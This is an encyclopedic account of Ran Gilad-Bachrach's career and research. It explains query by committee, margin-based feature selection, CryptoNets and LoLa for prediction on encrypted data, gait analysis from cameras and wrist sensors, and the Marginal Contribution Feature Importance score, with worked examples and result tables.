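# Ran Gilad-Bachrach: career and research, from learning theory to AI in medicine

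## Career, and the doctoral work on learning from few labels

Ran Gilad-Bachrach is an Israeli machine learning researcher who runs the MLwell laboratory at Tel Aviv University, where he is an associate professor in biomedical engineering. He trained as a theorist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, spent more than a decade at Intel and Microsoft, and now works mainly on machine learning for health.

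Machine learning is the study of programs that work out rules from examples. The resulting rule, called a model, turns inputs into a prediction. Each measured input, such as a patient's age or the activity of one gene, is a feature, and the correct answer for an example, such as a diagnosis, is its label. A neural network is a model built from layers of weighted sums, each followed by a simple nonlinear function. Large neural networks are the usual example of a black-box model, one too complex for a person to follow from input to prediction.

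Much of Gilad-Bachrach's early work is about how few labels a learning program needs. Labels tend to be harder to get than the data itself. A hospital stores scans automatically, for example, but a doctor has to look at each one to label it.

### From Jerusalem to Tel Aviv

He published his first papers as Ran Bachrach. The earliest listed in *Ran Gilad-Bachrach*, his entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, is from 1997. He wrote it with Ran El-Yaniv, on algorithms that keep a list in a useful order without knowing which items users will request next. In 1999 he published with Shai Fine and Eli Shamir on query by committee, a method for choosing which examples to label, and he returned to this method during his doctorate.

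He completed that doctorate in 2006 under Naftali Tishby, with the thesis *To PAC and beyond*. Tishby, who died in August 2021, was a physicist by training who brought statistical physics and information theory into the study of learning. *Prof. Naftali Tishby passes away at the age of 68*, an obituary from ELSC, the Hebrew University's brain research centre, describes him as the father of machine learning in Israel. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a framework that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, as Xiao (2009) notes in *New Perspectives on the Complexity of Computational Learning*. It concerns whether a learner that sees a reasonable number of random examples can, with high probability, find a rule that is seldom wrong. In the formal version, given in Czech Technical University's *Computational Learning Theory*, a learner with a fixed error ε and failure probability δ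 must reach error ε or less with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the distribution of the examples, and the number of examples may grow only polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ.

His closest collaborator in those years was Amir Navot, another Tishby student, who finished in the same year, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Naftali Z Tishby*.

Gilad-Bachrach then worked at Intel Research, where he founded a machine learning group, according to *Prof. Bachrach Ran Gilad*, a profile by Ramot, Tel Aviv University's technology transfer company. His time there overlapped with his doctorate, since a 2005 paper lists Intel as one of his affiliations. He published with Aharon Bar-Hillel and Liat Ein-Dor on tuning the capacity of workstations (2007) and on dividing labelling work among many people (2009).

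He started at Microsoft as an applied researcher on the search engine Bing and later became a principal researcher at Microsoft Research. He worked with Ofer Dekel, Ohad Shamir and Lin Xiao on distributing learning across many machines, and with Christopher Burges on choosing among competing classifiers. He and the cryptographers Kristin Lauter, Kim Laine and Michael Naehrig built CryptoNets, a neural network that makes predictions on encrypted data. He also studied technology for coping with stress, in collaboration with Mary Czerwinski.

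He joined Tel Aviv University in 2019, according to the university's *Prof. Ran Gilad-Bachrach*. Besides running MLwell, he heads the university's Digital Sciences for Hi-Tech programme and belongs to its Sagol Brain Research Center. He is also still a visiting researcher at Microsoft, and his page there, *Ran Gilad-Bachrach*, gives his goals as improving health, well-being and education through technology. Amir Globerson, another former Tishby student, is a frequent co-author at Tel Aviv. They work with Maya Bechler-Speicher on learning from graphs, which are data about things and the links between them, and ML Anthology's *Gilad-Bachrach, Ran* lists a joint paper as recent as 2025. He has also worked with Amnon Catav on finding which medical measurements matter, and with Hofit Wasserman Rozen and Niva Elkin-Koren on the legal case against relying on AI explanations.

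### Query by committee

In the standard set-up, the learner receives a labelled random sample. Query by committee instead gives the learner a stream of unlabelled examples, and the learner requests a label only where the answer is likely to be informative. H. Sebastian Seung, Manfred Opper and Haim Sompolinsky proposed the method in 1992. *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm* (Freund, Seung, Shamir and Tishby, 1997) explained in some generality why the method saves labels.

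Many rules fit all the labels seen so far, and learning theorists call this set the version space. When a new example arrives, the learner draws two rules at random from the version space. If they agree on its label, the learner discards the example; otherwise it requests the label and throws out every rule that got the answer wrong.

For example, suppose there is one feature, a blood measurement scaled to run from 0 to 1, and patients at or above some cut-off have label 1 while those below it have label 0. The cut-off is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. After a few labels, it must lie between the highest measurement with label 0 and the lowest with label 1, so the label of any new patient outside that interval is already determined. If a new patient's measurement is a fraction t of the way along the interval, the committee splits when one of its two random cut-offs falls to the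 left of the measurement and the other to the right, which happens with probability 2t(1 − t).

This is one half at the middle of the interval, 0.18 a tenth of the way along, and about 0.02 a hundredth of the way along. The questions are therefore concentrated near the middle, where an answer rules out the most. About 69% of them fall in the middle half of the interval, compared with 50% of patients who arrive at random.

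Freund and colleagues show that a threshold drawn at random from the interval errs with a probability of one third of the interval's length. A label at the exact midpoint halves that error. The committee does slightly worse, because it sometimes accepts a point that divides the interval unevenly, and each of its questions shrinks the interval to 60% of its length on average. Labels at random points do far worse, since most soon fall outside the interval and add nothing. After n such labels the expected error is 2/(3(n + 2)), which gives the following counts.

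| Expected error | Labels at random points | Query by committee | Always the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65 | 7 | 6 |
| 0.1% | 665 | 12 | 9 |
| 0.01% | 6,665 | 16 | 12 |

Each tenfold cut in error requires ten times as many labels if patients are chosen at random, but only four or five more if the committee chooses them. However, when the interval has length L, the learner goes through about 3/L unlabelled patients for each question, so at an error of 0.1% it inspects roughly a thousand patients to find one worth asking about. This is worthwhile wherever unlabelled examples are nearly free.

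Constructing the midpoint question directly, without a committee, works on a line but fails in a slightly richer problem given by Freund and colleagues. In their problem there are two kinds of patient, each with its own cut-off, so the remaining possibilities form a rectangle. A question at the midpoint of either side halves the rectangle's area, which is the most that one yes-or-no answer can achieve. But the error depends on the perimeter, so a learner that keeps asking about the first kind of patient gains the maximum information every time and never learns the second cut-off. The committee avoids this problem because it filters patients as they arrive. Once the first cut-off is nearly settled, its members rarely disagree about patients of the first kind.

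There was also a practical reason to filter. Eric Baum and Kevin Lang had earlier tried an algorithm that constructs its own questions as images of handwritten characters, but many of the images contained no recognisable character.

The general proof compares how fast information grows from random examples and from questions. Labels of random examples become more predictable as learning goes on, so their total information grows only logarithmically with their number. If every question the committee accepts carries at least some fixed amount of information, the total from questions grows in proportion to their number. Both can be true only if the gaps between questions keep widening. Freund and colleagues derive from this that the method reaches error ε with a number of labels proportional to log(1/ε), after looking at a number of examples proportional to (1/ε) log(1/δε). They also show that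 the condition on information holds for an important family of rules. For one class of linear rules, with everything uniformly distributed, a question carries more than 0.672 bits on average in any number of dimensions.

Under their stopping rule, the learner stops after a long enough run of agreement between committee members. From the learner's point of view, the true rule is a random draw from the version space, just as each committee member is. So the chance that two members disagree about a new example equals the chance that a given member is wrong about it. A long run of agreement is therefore evidence that the error is small, and the learner needs no labels for a test.

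These guarantees require strong assumptions. Labels must be free of noise, and the learner must know the distribution from which the true rule comes. The learner must also be able to draw a rule at random from the version space, which is trivial on a line but was too slow to be practical for most real problems.

### Making the sampling practical

The obstacle is the number of dimensions, because drawing a random point from a region of a high-dimensional space takes far too long. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and predicts from the sign of the sum, so even a small photograph with 5,100 pixels requires 5,100 weights, each of which adds a dimension. The 1999 paper with Fine and Shamir had already used random walks to address this problem, but in *Query By Committee Made Real* (2005), Gilad-Bachrach, Navot and Tishby judged that every known method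 still took an unreasonable amount of time and that nobody had implemented the algorithm as it stood.

Their solution uses the fact that the learner needs the committee's two random rules only to predict the label of one new example. That prediction, and each rule's fit with the earlier labels, depends only on the part of the rule that lies in the space spanned by the new example and those already labelled. After k labels, this space has at most k + 1 dimensions, however many pixels there are. Gilad-Bachrach and his co-authors proved that sampling uniformly from the part of the version space that lies in this space gives each prediction with exactly the same probability as sampling from the whole version space.

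The slice also let the method learn curved boundaries. All the calculations in the slice use inner products between examples. Replacing them with a kernel, a standard technique that substitutes another measure of similarity, lets a linear method draw a nonlinear boundary. The algorithm is therefore called Kernel Query By Committee, or KQBC.

To sample from the slice, they used a random walk called hit-and-run. Each step takes a line through the current point in a random direction and jumps to a random place on the part of the line inside the region. The proofs available at the time required a number of steps that grows with roughly the cube of the dimension, with very large constants. The experiments used fewer, between a couple of hundred and a couple of thousand.

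The first test compared KQBC with a support vector machine, then a leading classifier, which received its labels in random order. It used artificial data with a known linear rule, and the results were averaged over 50 trials. In 15 dimensions, after 120 labels, the support vector machine had an error of about 6% and KQBC about 0.7%. The curves fitted to the results imply that KQBC's error fell exponentially, but more slowly as the dimension grew, halving with roughly every 6 labels in 5 dimensions, every 20 in 15 dimensions and every 67 in 45.

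The second test was to tell men from women in 1,456 photographs of faces, some with scarves or sunglasses. Each of 20 random splits used 1,000 images for training and 456 for testing. With 140 labels, KQBC's error averaged 3.6 percentage points lower than the support vector machine's. A support vector machine trained on the images KQBC had picked had an error between the two, which suggests that the choice of images accounts for only part of the gain. The last images KQBC picked were hard ones, overexposed or partly covered.

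The gain on faces is much smaller than on the artificial data, where the theory's assumptions are guaranteed to hold. Both experiments compare a learner that chooses which examples to have labeled with one that does not. Gilad-Bachrach and his co-authors did not compare the first learner with other algorithms that choose their examples, and left that for later work.

### Choosing what to label today

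The general approach is now called active learning, and query by committee is one of its standard strategies. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) lists it beside uncertainty sampling, which picks the examples a single model is least sure about, and describes similar selection in training language models on human preferences. Retraining a large model after every label takes too much computation, so practitioners now choose examples to label in batches, as MIT's *Growing or Compressing Datasets* explains.

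It is less clear whether choosing which examples to label still helps. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. They began with 30 labelled comments, added 50 in each of ten rounds, and tried four strategies for choosing them, none of which reliably beat random selection. The setting is very different from that of the 1997 theory. A language model had already filtered the pool to comments about immigration, and the labels were noisy, since the human annotators agreed with one another only moderately.

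The same study also includes a more direct challenge to learning from few labels, since there is little point in rationing labels if a language model can produce them cheaply. GPT-5.2 labelled all 25,974 comments in the pool for $28, about a tenth of a cent each, while 3,800 human labels cost $316. Classifiers trained on the model's labels did better than those trained on the human labels, but only when the model answered the same two questions as the human annotators, one about the topic and one about hostility.

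*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (2025), a blog summary of a Google Research post, describes a project that replaced about 100,000 crowd-sourced labels with 250 to 450 expert labels for examples near the boundary between the classes. The resulting models were closer to the experts' judgement. Because the project changed both who labelled the examples and how they were selected, the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the selection.

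Testing still needs trustworthy labels, and Hakimi and colleagues kept 1,200 human-labelled comments for evaluation. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) describes a way to choose which test items to label. On average, it needs about 23% fewer labels than random choice to estimate a model's performance with the same precision.

### Choosing features by margin

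During the doctorate, Gilad-Bachrach also worked on reducing the number of features a classifier needs. *Margin Based Feature Selection* (Gilad-Bachrach, Navot and Tishby, 2004) starts from the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new example the label of the most similar old one. An example's margin is half the difference between its distance to the nearest example with a different label and its distance to the nearest with the same label. The larger the margin, the safer the classification, so a set of features is scored by the sum of the margins it produces. The paper presents two algorithms. G-flip goes through the features repeatedly, adding or dropping each one according to which raises the score. Simba gives every feature a weight and adjusts the weights gradually, recalculating the distances as it goes. On the same face photographs, 1,000 pixels chosen by Simba gave 92.8% accuracy,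 against 91.5% for all 5,100. G-flip was tested on a competition task of telling cancerous from normal tissue, with 10,000 features and 200 training examples. After a preliminary step that combined the original measurements, it kept 76 features, and a classifier using them had an error of 12.66%, against 10.76% for the best competition entry. In the face task, Simba took most of its pixels from one side of the face, because the other side largely repeats the same information. That makes sense for a compact classifier, but it doesn't mean that the other side carries little information.

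## Microsoft Research: prediction on encrypted data

At Microsoft, Gilad-Bachrach worked on a different obstacle to using machine learning in medicine. Suppose a hospital wants to know how likely a patient is to be readmitted, and a cloud company sells predictions from a model that estimates this well. Regulations forbid the hospital from showing the company the patient's file, and the company, which charges per prediction, doesn't want to give its model away. In *Crypto-Nets* (2014), Xie, Bilenko, Gilad-Bachrach and three colleagues, including the cryptographers Lauter and Naehrig, posed this problem and proposed that the company run its model on an encrypted file that it can't read.

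### Computing without decrypting

Ordinary encryption protects a file in storage or on its way to someone, but anyone who wants to compute with the contents has to decrypt them first. Homomorphic encryption removes that step. Besides an encryption function E and a decryption function D, it provides two operations on encrypted numbers, or ciphertexts. They are written ⊕ and ⊗, and for any whole numbers a and b

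D(E(a) ⊕ E(b)) = a + b and D(E(a) ⊗ E(b)) = a × b.

Neither operation requires the secret key, and recovering a from E(a) without that key is computationally infeasible. The hospital and the company can therefore proceed as follows.

1. The hospital encrypts every number in the patient's file with a key that it keeps to itself, and sends the ciphertexts to the company.
2. The company runs its model on the ciphertexts, using ⊕ wherever the model would add and ⊗ wherever it would multiply.
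3. The company sends back the result, which is itself a ciphertext.
4. The hospital decrypts the result and reads the prediction.

The company learns neither what was in the file nor what its own model predicted. An earlier proposal for neural networks, from 2007, had the model's owner send intermediate results back to the data's owner at every step the encryption couldn't handle, which was slow and leaked information about the model. Xie and colleagues' method needed only one message in each direction.

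In a toy version of such encryption, the secret key is 1,001 and each message is a single digit. Encryption adds a small random multiple of 10, which is the noise, and a large random multiple of 1,001. The digit 3 might become 3 + 20 + 52 × 1,001 = 52,075, and 2 might become 2 + 10 + 37 × 1,001 = 37,049. Decryption divides by 1,001 and keeps the last digit of the remainder. The two ciphertexts add up to 89,124, which leaves a remainder of 35 and so decrypts to 5. Their product leaves a remainder of 276 and decrypts to 6.

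The remainders started at 23 and 12. Addition produced a remainder of only 35, but multiplication produced 276. Multiplying by the second ciphertext again would make the remainder 276 × 12 = 3,312, which is larger than the key, 1,001. Dividing by the key would then leave 309, so the result would decrypt to 9 instead of 2, the last digit of 3 × 2 × 2. Real schemes use polynomials instead of single numbers and are vastly harder to break, but noise limits them in much the same way. Larger parameters allow more noise but make ciphertexts bigger and arithmetic slower.

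### Why the network has to be shallow

The weighted sums in a neural network need only addition and multiplication, but each sum is followed by a nonlinear activation function. One common activation function turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Another, the sigmoid, is an S-shaped curve. Additions and multiplications can produce only polynomials, and neither of these functions is a polynomial.

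Xie and colleagues proved that a suitable polynomial always exists. A network built from continuous functions is itself continuous, and by the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a polynomial can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired on a closed and bounded range of inputs. However, the theorem does not limit the polynomial's degree, and evaluating a high-degree polynomial takes many multiplications. If a polynomial of degree d replaces the activation function in each of l layers, the whole network has degree d to the power l.

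A polynomial must have a degree of at least 2 to be nonlinear, and the working version of CryptoNets squares each number. Two layers of squaring give a polynomial of degree 4, but ten give one of degree 1,024. To keep the degree low, Xie and colleagues suggested training a deep network as usual, using it to label a large set of examples, and then training a shallow but wide network on those examples to imitate it. They cited evidence that networks with one or two hidden layers can perform almost as well as deep ones.

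In earlier work with Thore Graepel, Lauter and Naehrig had avoided the problem by using linear and other low-degree models. These are easy to evaluate on encrypted data but can't match neural networks at recognising images or speech.

### CryptoNets on handwritten digits

The 2014 paper contained no experiments. *CryptoNets* (Gilad-Bachrach, Dowlin and colleagues, 2016) presented a working system and tested it on MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The system recognised 99% of the digits correctly and made about 59,000 predictions an hour on a single PC.

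That rate depends on packing many images together. Each ciphertext holds a long row of numbers in separate slots, and an addition or multiplication acts on all the slots at once. CryptoNets uses one ciphertext for each of the 784 pixel positions and gives each image its own slot, so the first ciphertext holds the first pixel of every image in the batch. Running the network once then classifies the whole batch.

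The number of slots is a power of two. With 4,096 slots, 59,000 predictions an hour works out to one batch every 250 seconds, or about 0.06 seconds per image. This fits *CryptoNets* (Bickson, 2017), a blog post about a lecture by Gilad-Bachrach, which gives a running time of around five minutes and a batch size of up to a few thousand.

An empty slot takes as long to process as a full one, so a hospital that wants a prediction for one patient also waits about four minutes. The provider can't fill the spare slots with other customers' records, because this kind of encryption can't combine data encrypted under different keys. The design would suit a hospital that scores thousands of its own patients overnight, but it is much less suitable for a dentist who sends a single X-ray, which is another use Xie and colleagues had in mind.

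### Cutting the wait

*Low Latency Privacy Preserving Inference* (Brutzkus, Elisha and Gilad-Bachrach, 2019) addressed this case with LoLa (Low-Latency CryptoNets), a system that fills the slots with different parts of one image instead of the same part of many images.

A weighted sum now has to add numbers in different slots of the same ciphertext. To do this, LoLa uses a third operation, rotation, which shifts every number along by a chosen number of slots. Suppose multiplying the features by their weights leaves 2, 5, 1 and 4 in a ciphertext with four slots. Rotating by one slot gives 4, 2, 5, 1, and adding this to the original gives 6, 7, 6, 5. Rotating that result by two slots gives 6, 5, 6, 7, and adding the two gives the sum, 12, in every slot. For the 784 pixels of a digit, padded to 1,024, a weighted sum takes one multiplication and ten rotations, each followed by an addition, compared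 with 784 multiplications when each pixel has its own ciphertext.

No single arrangement is best for every layer, so LoLa switches arrangements during the computation. The first layer of the digit network slides a window of 5 by 5 pixels across the image and computes the same weighted sums at each of 169 positions. The user sends 25 ciphertexts, one for each place in the window, and each holds the pixels that fall in that place at all 169 positions. Multiplying each ciphertext by its weight and adding the results gives the weighted sum for every position at once. The layer does this for five sets of weights, which produces 845 numbers. LoLa joins these into a single ciphertext and squares them all with one multiplication. It then places eight copies side by side so that it can compute the next layer's 100 sums eight at a time, in 13 rounds.

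On Brutzkus and colleagues' test machine, the original CryptoNets took 205 seconds to answer a request. A rewrite with a newer encryption library, better memory management and several processor cores in parallel cut this to 24.8 seconds. The new arrangements then cut it to 2.2 seconds, with the same network and accuracy.

| Images | Version | Time for one prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
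| MNIST, handwritten digits | LoLa | 2.2 seconds | 98.95% |
| MNIST, handwritten digits | LoLa with a smaller network | 0.29 seconds | 96.92% |
| CIFAR-10, ten kinds of object | LoLa | 730 seconds | 74.1% |
| CalTech-101, 101 kinds of object | Linear model on ready-made features | 0.16 seconds | 81.6% |

LoLa improves on CryptoNets only in waiting time. At 2.2 seconds per digit, it can process about 1,600 digits an hour one at a time, far fewer than CryptoNets can with full batches.

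Larger networks need much more memory and time. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, Brutzkus and colleagues trained a network with more than 500,000 weights, compared with fewer than 90,000 in the network for the digits. The CryptoNets arrangement would have needed hundreds of gigabytes of memory to run it. LoLa needed 12 gigabytes but took 12 minutes per image, nearly all of them in the second layer. A rival system from the same period took more than six hours per image and was slightly more accurate, at 76.7%.

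For the CalTech-101 result, the user first runs AlexNet, an image-recognition network, on the unencrypted photograph and takes the output of one of its last layers as a compact description. The user encrypts only this description and sends it to the service, which applies a linear model to it. The method is fast because the user does most of the computing, so it does not help someone who turned to the cloud for lack of computing power. Brutzkus and colleagues instead had in mind a medical institution that has trained a small model on its patients' X-rays and wants to offer predictions to others without giving the model away.

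### Limits

All these systems make predictions on encrypted data, but their developers trained the networks on unencrypted data. Xie and colleagues showed that training on encrypted data is possible in principle, but concluded that it was feasible only for small datasets or simple models, because each training step uses the result of the previous one and the degree of the polynomial therefore grows with the number of steps. Gilad-Bachrach continued to work on this problem, and dblp lists a 2017 paper with Melissa Chase and others on private collaborative training of neural networks and a 2018 paper on logistic regression, a simple linear method, over encrypted data.

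Encryption also does not make a prediction more accurate or fair. The hospital decrypts the same answer the model would have given for unencrypted data. If the model underestimates the risk for one group of patients, the company is less able to notice because it sees neither the patients' data nor the predictions.

The secrecy of the data depends on the encryption scheme. Brutzkus and colleagues note that researchers had found weaknesses in the scheme CryptoNets used. LoLa uses a different scheme, with parameters set for 128 bits of security, which means the best known attack would take around 2^128 steps.

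### Encrypted prediction in 2026

Researchers now run language models with billions of weights on encrypted text. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that divides the work among several graphics processors (GPUs). It ran BERT-Base in 24.6 seconds on one Nvidia A100, compared with a reported 602 seconds for an earlier system, THOR. On eight of the newer H100s, it took 4.9 seconds. Processing an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens, or roughly a hundred words, with Llama-3-8B, which has eight billion weights, took 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) released a complete implementation for the same model that anyone can use, described in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*. It takes 366.4 seconds on one H100 for a prompt of the same length.

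These are large advances on 205 seconds for a handwritten digit, but encrypted prediction is still too slow for a conversation. Each of these times covers one pass over the prompt, and the model needs another pass for every further token of its reply. Without encryption, one pass takes well under a second.

Network depth is no longer the barrier it was for CryptoNets. Both systems use bootstrapping, which refreshes a ciphertext partway through so the computation can continue. Xie and colleagues had set it aside as too slow, but one bootstrap now takes about 19 milliseconds on an H100. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, each with several nonlinear steps.

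Those steps still have to become additions and multiplications. A fixed polynomial is accurate only over a limited range of inputs, and a wider range generally requires a higher degree. This is a problem for language models because a few of their internal values are far larger than the rest. Fan and colleagues reduce the problem with a mathematical transformation that spreads the large values over many features. They choose each range from sample texts, then add safety margins and checks because later prompts may produce values outside it.

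Their privacy guarantee also assumes that the server is curious but honest, meaning that it may try to learn the prompt but will run the agreed computation. The guarantee wouldn't protect a hospital from a company that secretly substituted a cheaper model.

### Measuring walking with a games camera

Gilad-Bachrach also worked on health more directly in these years. Gradual changes in how a person walks can be a sign of Parkinson's disease, diabetes or Alzheimer's disease, according to *Gait analysis using the Kinect sensor*, a 2012 demonstration. Measuring these changes usually required an expensive laboratory or sensors worn on the body. In *Full Body Gait Analysis with Kinect*, Gabel, Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues (2012) instead used the Kinect, a cheap depth camera that Microsoft sold for its Xbox games console. Its software tracks 20 points on the body about 30 times a second.

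Twenty-three people aged 26 to 56 walked back and forth along a path of about seven metres. They wore pressure sensors under the heel and big toe of one shoe, or a gyroscope on one wrist, and these readings served as labels. A model made of 150 small decision trees learned to predict the readings from the position, speed and acceleration of each point the camera tracked, so the trained system needs only the camera. A simple set of rules turned the predicted heel and toe pressures into the start and end of each stride.

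Gabel and colleagues tested the model on each participant in turn after training it on the others. Strides averaged a little over 1.1 seconds, and the model's estimates of their duration were off by 45 milliseconds for the left foot and 32 for the right, or about one camera frame. Shorter phases of the stride were harder to time. The error for the phase when the foot is in the air was about 70 milliseconds, or 13% of its length. The correlation between the predicted speed of the arm swing and the gyroscope's readings was above 0.91.

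In a second test, Gabel and colleagues trained the model on people filmed from the side, near the floor, and applied it to others filmed from the ceiling. They describe the loss of accuracy as slight, which is true for the arms, but the error for left strides roughly doubled, to 98 milliseconds, although this figure comes from only eight strides. They left medical usefulness to further research. Gilad-Bachrach later studied gait again at Tel Aviv, using wrist-worn sensors.

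### PopTherapy

In *PopTherapy*, Paredes, Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues (2014) tried to help people cope with stress through their phones, on a scale that individual or group therapy can't reach. They turned popular web applications into very short stress-management activities. A machine learning system recommended activities and learned which ones suited each person in which circumstances.

After four weeks, participants in the user study reported being more aware of their stress, having fewer depression-related symptoms and knowing new, simple ways to cope. Those who received the system's recommendations and could not choose a different activity also tended to cope more constructively. This tendency is the main evidence that the recommender itself helped, since the activities could have produced the other improvements regardless of how they were chosen.

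## Tel Aviv University: finding which medical measurements matter

According to Tel Aviv University, the MLwell (Machine Learning for Health and Well-Being) laboratory aims to give people everywhere access to personalised medicine and "precision psychology". The aim is for both to be effective and affordable, to protect privacy and meet other ethical requirements, and to respect the biological, cultural and behavioural differences between people. The laboratory's publications include a 2021 study on detecting an impending stroke from people's internet searches. dblp also lists work from those years on rewording health advertisements to make them more effective.

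### Detecting walking from the wrist

One clinical study, like the Kinect work, looked at how people walk. A camera records people only while they walk in front of it, but a wrist sensor can record them for days. Wrists also move when people wash dishes or brush their teeth, so a program first has to find the stretches of walking. In *Gait Detection from a Wrist-Worn Sensor Using Machine Learning Methods*, Brand, Schwartz and colleagues (2022) compared five ways of doing this. They recruited 12 older adults without Parkinson's disease and 18 people with it, with average ages of 76 and 73. The participants wore a motion sensor on one wrist for up to ten days and another on the lower back, where walking is much easier to recognise. The researchers used the readings from the back to label which parts of the wrist data were walking.

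The best of the five was a neural network that another group had designed for smartphone data.

| | Without Parkinson's | With Parkinson's |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.2% | 91.7% |
| Share of actual walking that the network found | 69.8% | 72.9% |
| Share of detected walking that was real | 61.4% | 40.9% |

Accuracy is a misleading measure here. Walking took up only about 7% of the recordings, so a program that never detected walking would be correct about 93% of the time, which is better than the network did for people with Parkinson's.

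The network was more useful for estimating how much someone walks in a day than for measuring how well they walk. When Brand and colleagues counted only the moments that the network rated at least 90% likely to be walking, the daily totals correlated with the back sensor's at 0.95 for older adults without Parkinson's and 0.85 for people with it. For the regularity of strides, the correlations were 0.48 and 0.34. The study also introduced a method that learns what one kind of movement looks like and flags whatever differs from it. That method did well on healthy younger adults, but in the two older groups, only 30% and 21% of the walking it detected was real.

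Several members of the team continued without Gilad-Bachrach. In *Automated Gait Detection in Older Adults during Daily-Living using Self-Supervised Learning* (2024), Brand, Kluge and colleagues developed a network that first learns from unlabelled wrist recordings. Wrist sensors still generally do worse than sensors on the back or ankle, according to *Quantifying arm swing in Parkinson’s disease*, a 2025 paper from another group.

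### Importance to a model and importance to a disease

Suppose a biologist trains a model to predict a disease from the activity of many genes and wants to know which genes to study further. The usual tool is feature importance, a score for how much each feature contributes to the model's predictions. But the activity of different genes often rises and falls together, and a model that uses one gene from such a group gains little from the rest. It may ignore them even if they are just as closely tied to the disease. Feature importance can therefore help an engineer check which genes the model uses, but it can miss genes the biologist needs to know about.

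Catav, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, designed a score for the biologist. They start from a function ν, where ν(S) is how much the best predictor using only the features in the set S improves on the best constant guess. With no features the value is 0, and adding features never lowers it, because the best predictor can ignore them.

Two simple methods use ν to score a single feature. The first measures the feature's value alone, which fails when features matter only in combination. For example, if a disease occurs in people who have exactly one of two gene variants, each variant alone may carry no information. The second, ablation, removes the feature from the full set and measures how much the value drops. If the data contain a copy of the feature, the drop is zero, however informative the feature is.

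The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide costs or gains fairly among people who cooperate, takes combinations into account. It adds the features one at a time in some order and records how much ν rises when each one joins. A feature's score is its average rise over all possible orders:

Shapley(f) = (1/n!) × the sum, over all n! orders, of [ν(features before f, together with f) − ν(features before f)].

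SHAP, a method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, applies this to a trained model's individual predictions, for example to show how much a patient's age raised the predicted risk. A related method, SAGE, applies it to a model's overall accuracy.

Suppose two features are identical and each predicts a disease perfectly, so that ν is 1 for any set containing at least one of them. Whichever comes first in the order adds 1, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each scores 1/2. With three copies each scores 1/3, and with ten copies 1/10, although every copy still predicts the disease perfectly. This division is reasonable for splitting a bill, but it means that a biologist who suspects one biochemical pathway, and therefore measures many proteins from it, will lower the score of every one of them.

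### Marginal contribution feature importance

Catav and colleagues replace the average with a maximum. Their score, Marginal Contribution Feature Importance (MCI), is the largest gain that a feature brings to any set of other features:

MCI(f) = max over all S ⊆ F of [ν(S ∪ {f}) − ν(S)],

where F is the full set of features. In the example with identical features, each copy adds 1 to the empty set, so each scores 1 however many copies there are.

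In a second example from the paper, a disease occurs when protein 1 is present together with at least one of proteins 2 and 3. Each protein is present in half of all people, independently of the others, and ν measures information in bits. The table shows the effect of adding three more copies of protein 1 to the data.

| | Shapley value | Shapley value with the copies | MCI, with or without the copies |
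|---|---|---|---|
| Protein 1 | 0.65 | 0.15 for each copy | 0.75 |
| Protein 2 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Protein 3 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

Protein 1 is necessary for the disease, but once the copies are added to the data, its Shapley value is the lowest of the three. MCI also identifies the set of other features to which a feature adds the most. Protein 1, for example, adds the most when proteins 2 and 3 are already known.

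The choice of a maximum follows from three axioms.

1. Marginal contribution: a feature's score is at least what it adds to all the other features together.
2. Elimination: removing other features from the data can never raise a feature's score.
3. Minimalism: the score is the smallest one that satisfies the first two axioms.

To prove that only MCI satisfies all three axioms, let S be the set of features to which a given feature adds the most, and consider the data with only S and that feature. By the first axiom, the feature's score in this reduced data is at least that largest gain. By the second, its score in the full data is at least as high. The score therefore can't be lower than the largest gain, and under the third axiom it must equal that gain.

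MCI scores can add up to more than the features' combined predictive value. Three identical features that each score 1 have a total score of 3, although together they predict no better than one of them. Because MCI scores identical features equally, it is a poor guide to choosing a compact set of features. The feature-selection algorithms from Gilad-Bachrach's doctorate were designed to choose such a set.

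### Tests on medical data

The first medical test used gene activity from 571 patients, each with one of four subtypes of breast cancer. Catav and colleagues combined ten genes that earlier research had linked to breast cancer with 40 chosen at random, then checked how close to the top each method ranked the ten. The ranking measure in the table equals 1 for a perfect ranking and gives most weight to the highest places. In a second experiment, they drew a new set of 40 other genes five times and measured how much the order of the ten changed, where 0 means no change.

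| Method | Quality of top 3 | Quality of top 10 | Quality of top 20 | Change in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCI | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| Shapley value | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| SAGE | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Each gene alone | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.82 | – |
| Ablation | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.34 |

MCI did best, but scoring each gene alone did almost as well, takes far less computation, and gives scores that don't depend on which other genes are in the data. Catav and colleagues infer that these genes have no strong combined effects that their model could detect. MCI did better than the simple method in an artificial test where the label depended on the sign of the product of three numbers. Each number alone carried no information, so the simple method gave all three a score of zero. MCI identified all three, even after the researchers added noisy copies of one of them.

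The second medical dataset covered 7,889 hospital patients with bloodstream infections, and the task was to predict who would die. With all 20 features, the model reached an AUC of 0.80, meaning that if you picked one patient who died and one who survived at random, it would give the one who died the higher risk 80% of the time. Catav and colleagues compared the importance scores of the red blood cell count with and without five closely related measurements, such as haemoglobin. Adding these five raised the count's MCI score by 32% but lowered its Shapley value by 46% and its SAGE score by 47%. SAGE also gave haemoglobin a score of about zero, which the researchers call clinically troubling. Nobody knows the correct ranking of features for these patients, so the experiment shows how the scores respond to related measurements but can't establish which score is right.

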